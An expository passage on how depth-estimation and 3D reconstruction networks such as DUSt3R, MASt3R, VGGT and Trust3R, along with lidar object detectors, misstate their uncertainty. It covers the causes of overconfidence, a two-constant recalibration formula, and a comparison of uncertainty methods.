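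Hillemann and colleagues had already found VGGT's depth confidence overconfident, but they tested only one dataset, and their converted scale shows the direction of the miscalibration but not its size. Other designs also produce uncertainties of the wrong size. Marigold generates depth maps from random noise, and comparing several of its samples gives an uncertainty estimate. Its 90 percent intervals contained the correct depth for only 17 to 41 percent of pixels. UniDepth v2, which learns to predict its own error directly, was underconfident, with predicted errors 3 to 34 times too large.

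### Why the stated uncertainty is too small

Deng and colleagues first ruled out poor training. They trained a new confidence output on top of a frozen DUSt3R, and it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others. They also resumed training the published DUSt3R on one of its original datasets. The level began at 2.79, reached 1.10 after about 300 updates, and stayed near 1 for ten more passes over the data. Longer training would therefore not help, because the loss had already calibrated the confidence on the training images.

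Their explanation is that α/C estimates the average *training* error of pixels that look alike to the network. This estimate is correct only if the reference that defines the error, the way the predictions are rescaled, and the data all stay the same. They changed each of the three separately.

- **Reference.** Switching StreamVGGT from the other network's predictions to measured depths moved it from calibrated to 2.2 times too confident.
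- **Rescaling.** MASt3R learned absolute scale on some datasets and only relative shape on others. On one dataset, scoring its absolute scale gave errors 2.5 to 5.9 times the stated uncertainty for the most confident pixels. After rescaling the predictions, the ratio was 1.1 to 2.1, so scale accounted for 55 to 64 percent of the overconfidence there.
- **Data.** MonST3R and St4RTrack had levels of 1.38 and 0.98 on scenes they had trained on. On unseen scenes from the same datasets, these rose to 2.34 and 6.05.

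Errors in the measured depths could explain at most 12.7 percent of the failing bins. The type of scene mattered little, and results were no worse on datasets that a model had not been trained on.

A confidence trained this way is an aleatoric estimate, fitted to the errors that remain on the training scenes. The additional error on a new scene comes largely from what the network has not learned. An epistemic estimate is supposed to cover that part, but none of these models has one. If new scenes add a similar amount of error everywhere, that would also explain why the error at confident pixels exceeds the expected error by the largest factor. An additional error of 0.01 doubles an expected error of 0.01 but adds only a tenth to an expected error of 0.1.

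### A repair with two constants

Because the ranking is mostly right, a formula that stretches the scale can fix much of the problem without changing the order of the pixels. Deng and colleagues use

σ′ = e^c · σ^b

where σ is the stated uncertainty α/C. The constant c shifts the overall level, and b corrects the slope. With the median constants for DUSt3R and an α of 0.2, a stated uncertainty of 0.002 becomes 0.0067 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.040. The smaller value grows by a factor of 3.3 and the larger one by a factor of 2.

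When Deng and colleagues fitted the constants on half of a dataset's scenes and tested on the other half, the median combination went from being off by a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 1.11. For a dataset left out of the fitting, they used the median constants from the other twelve and were off by a factor of 1.35. A single multiplier chosen the same way reached 1.46, so the second constant adds only a modest improvement here. Its main benefit is in the slope, which a single multiplier cannot change.

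The gain also varies between models. On held-out datasets, MASt3R improved from 5.65 to 2.22 and DUSt3R from 1.78 to 1.42, while StreamVGGT, scored against its teacher, got slightly worse. With a few labelled scenes from the new setting, every model reached between 1.06 and 1.18.

The correction works for a dataset as a whole but not for every scene. After it, the 90 percent intervals contained 90.5 percent of the points in the median combination, but only a third of the scenes came within five percentage points of the target. Fitting one multiplier to each scene's own measured depths raised that share to 87 percent, but this is impractical because a user with measured depths would not need the network. Four published methods that weight the calibration images by their similarity to the new one did not help. Scenes with the same pattern of confidence values can have quite different errors,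 and Deng and colleagues could not predict without labels which scenes would be worse.

### Replacing the confidence output

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, propose a different output instead of a repair. Their method, Trust3R, freezes MASt3R and adds a small correction to its 3D points, along with an output for uncertainty. The new output describes a whole family of Gaussians for each point, through a matrix Ψ that sets their typical size and shape and two numbers, κ and ν, that stand for the amount of evidence. Both uncertainties then follow from a formula in one pass:

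aleatoric = Ψ / (ν − 4)

epistemic = Ψ / (κ(ν − 4))

The number κ acts like a count of earlier observations. If the aleatoric variance is 0.04 and κ is 4, the epistemic variance is 0.01.

The formula makes the epistemic part 1/κ of the aleatoric part, so the separation depends entirely on κ, which the data alone do not determine. Training compares the true point with a predicted distribution whose width depends on Ψ(κ + 1)/κ. Ψ = 1 with κ = 1 gives the same width as Ψ = 1.5 with κ = 3, so both fit the labels equally well, but the epistemic share of the total is 50 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. An extra penalty, the squared error multiplied by κ + ν, has to determine κ by pushing the evidence down where errors are large. The result is a useful warning signal, but its division into two kinds of uncertainty comes largely from the penalty.

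Zhu and colleagues compared Trust3R with MASt3R's own confidence, a variance head, 16 dropout passes and an ensemble of five, all built on MASt3R. They first aligned each prediction with the true points, so the test measures only how well the uncertainty ranks errors within an image. Sparsification error measures how far this ranking is from a perfect one when the least certain pixels are removed first, and lower is better. The values are averages over two indoor datasets and one outdoor one.

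| Method | Rank correlation with error | Sparsification error | Time per image pair (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R confidence | 0.41 | 0.205 | 49 |
| Variance head | 0.42 | 0.187 | 70 |
| Trust3R | 0.49 | 0.168 | 81 |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0.26 | 0.273 | 1,226 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.46 | 0.092 | 317 |

The variance head barely improves on the confidence, as expected, because their losses are nearly identical. Dropout is the slowest method and the worst at ranking errors. The ensemble has by far the lowest sparsification error, but Trust3R has a slightly higher correlation and takes a quarter of the ensemble's time.

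On a further dataset, Zhu and colleagues compared the parts of their uncertainty estimate. The epistemic part ranked errors best, with a correlation of 0.348, against 0.346 for the total and 0.309 for the aleatoric part. The gaps are small but in the direction the theory predicts for scenes unlike the training data.

Attaching the same output to VGGT doubled the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.32 to 0.64. Using Trust3R's uncertainty as weights in a system that tracks a moving camera reduced the position error by 7 percent. Transparent objects remained a problem. In identifying the pixels around the edges of glass and mirrors, Trust3R's uncertainty scored 0.479 and MASt3R's confidence scored 0.452, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Deng and colleagues also point out that a better ranking does not show whether the stated uncertainty is the right size.

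### Uncertain boxes

An object detector outputs a class and a box for every object it finds. The Kendall and Gal method applies to the box with little change. The network predicts a value and a log variance for each number that describes the box, such as its centre coordinates, its dimensions and, in 3D, its heading, and the Gaussian or Laplace loss trains both. Separate variances are useful because some of these numbers can be more uncertain than others. For example, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and if the pulses reach only the back of a distant car, the position of its rear is well determined but its length is mostly a guess.

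In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer used the method to estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in a lidar vehicle detector. The epistemic estimate, from dropout, was related to detection accuracy, while the aleatoric estimate depended on the vehicle's distance and how much of it was hidden. Modelling aleatoric uncertainty also improved detection by 1 to 5 percent. In a second paper from the same year, the group left out the sampling and kept the variance outputs, which raised average precision by up to nearly 9 percent in a detector that took 72 milliseconds per scan.

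Later tests found that the variances are often too large or too small. In 2019, Feng and colleagues reported that a lidar detector's uncertainties were miscalibrated and that simple corrections after training greatly reduced the problem. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff found in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) that common detectors overestimate the uncertainty of their boxes, whereas 3D reconstruction models tend to underestimate theirs. Users therefore need to check the scale of the uncertainty on labelled data before treating it as a distance.

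A depth network outputs a variance for every pixel, but a detector trains its box variances only on boxes matched to real objects. The variance for a box drawn around empty road is therefore an extrapolation, and an object the detector misses has no box and so no variance.
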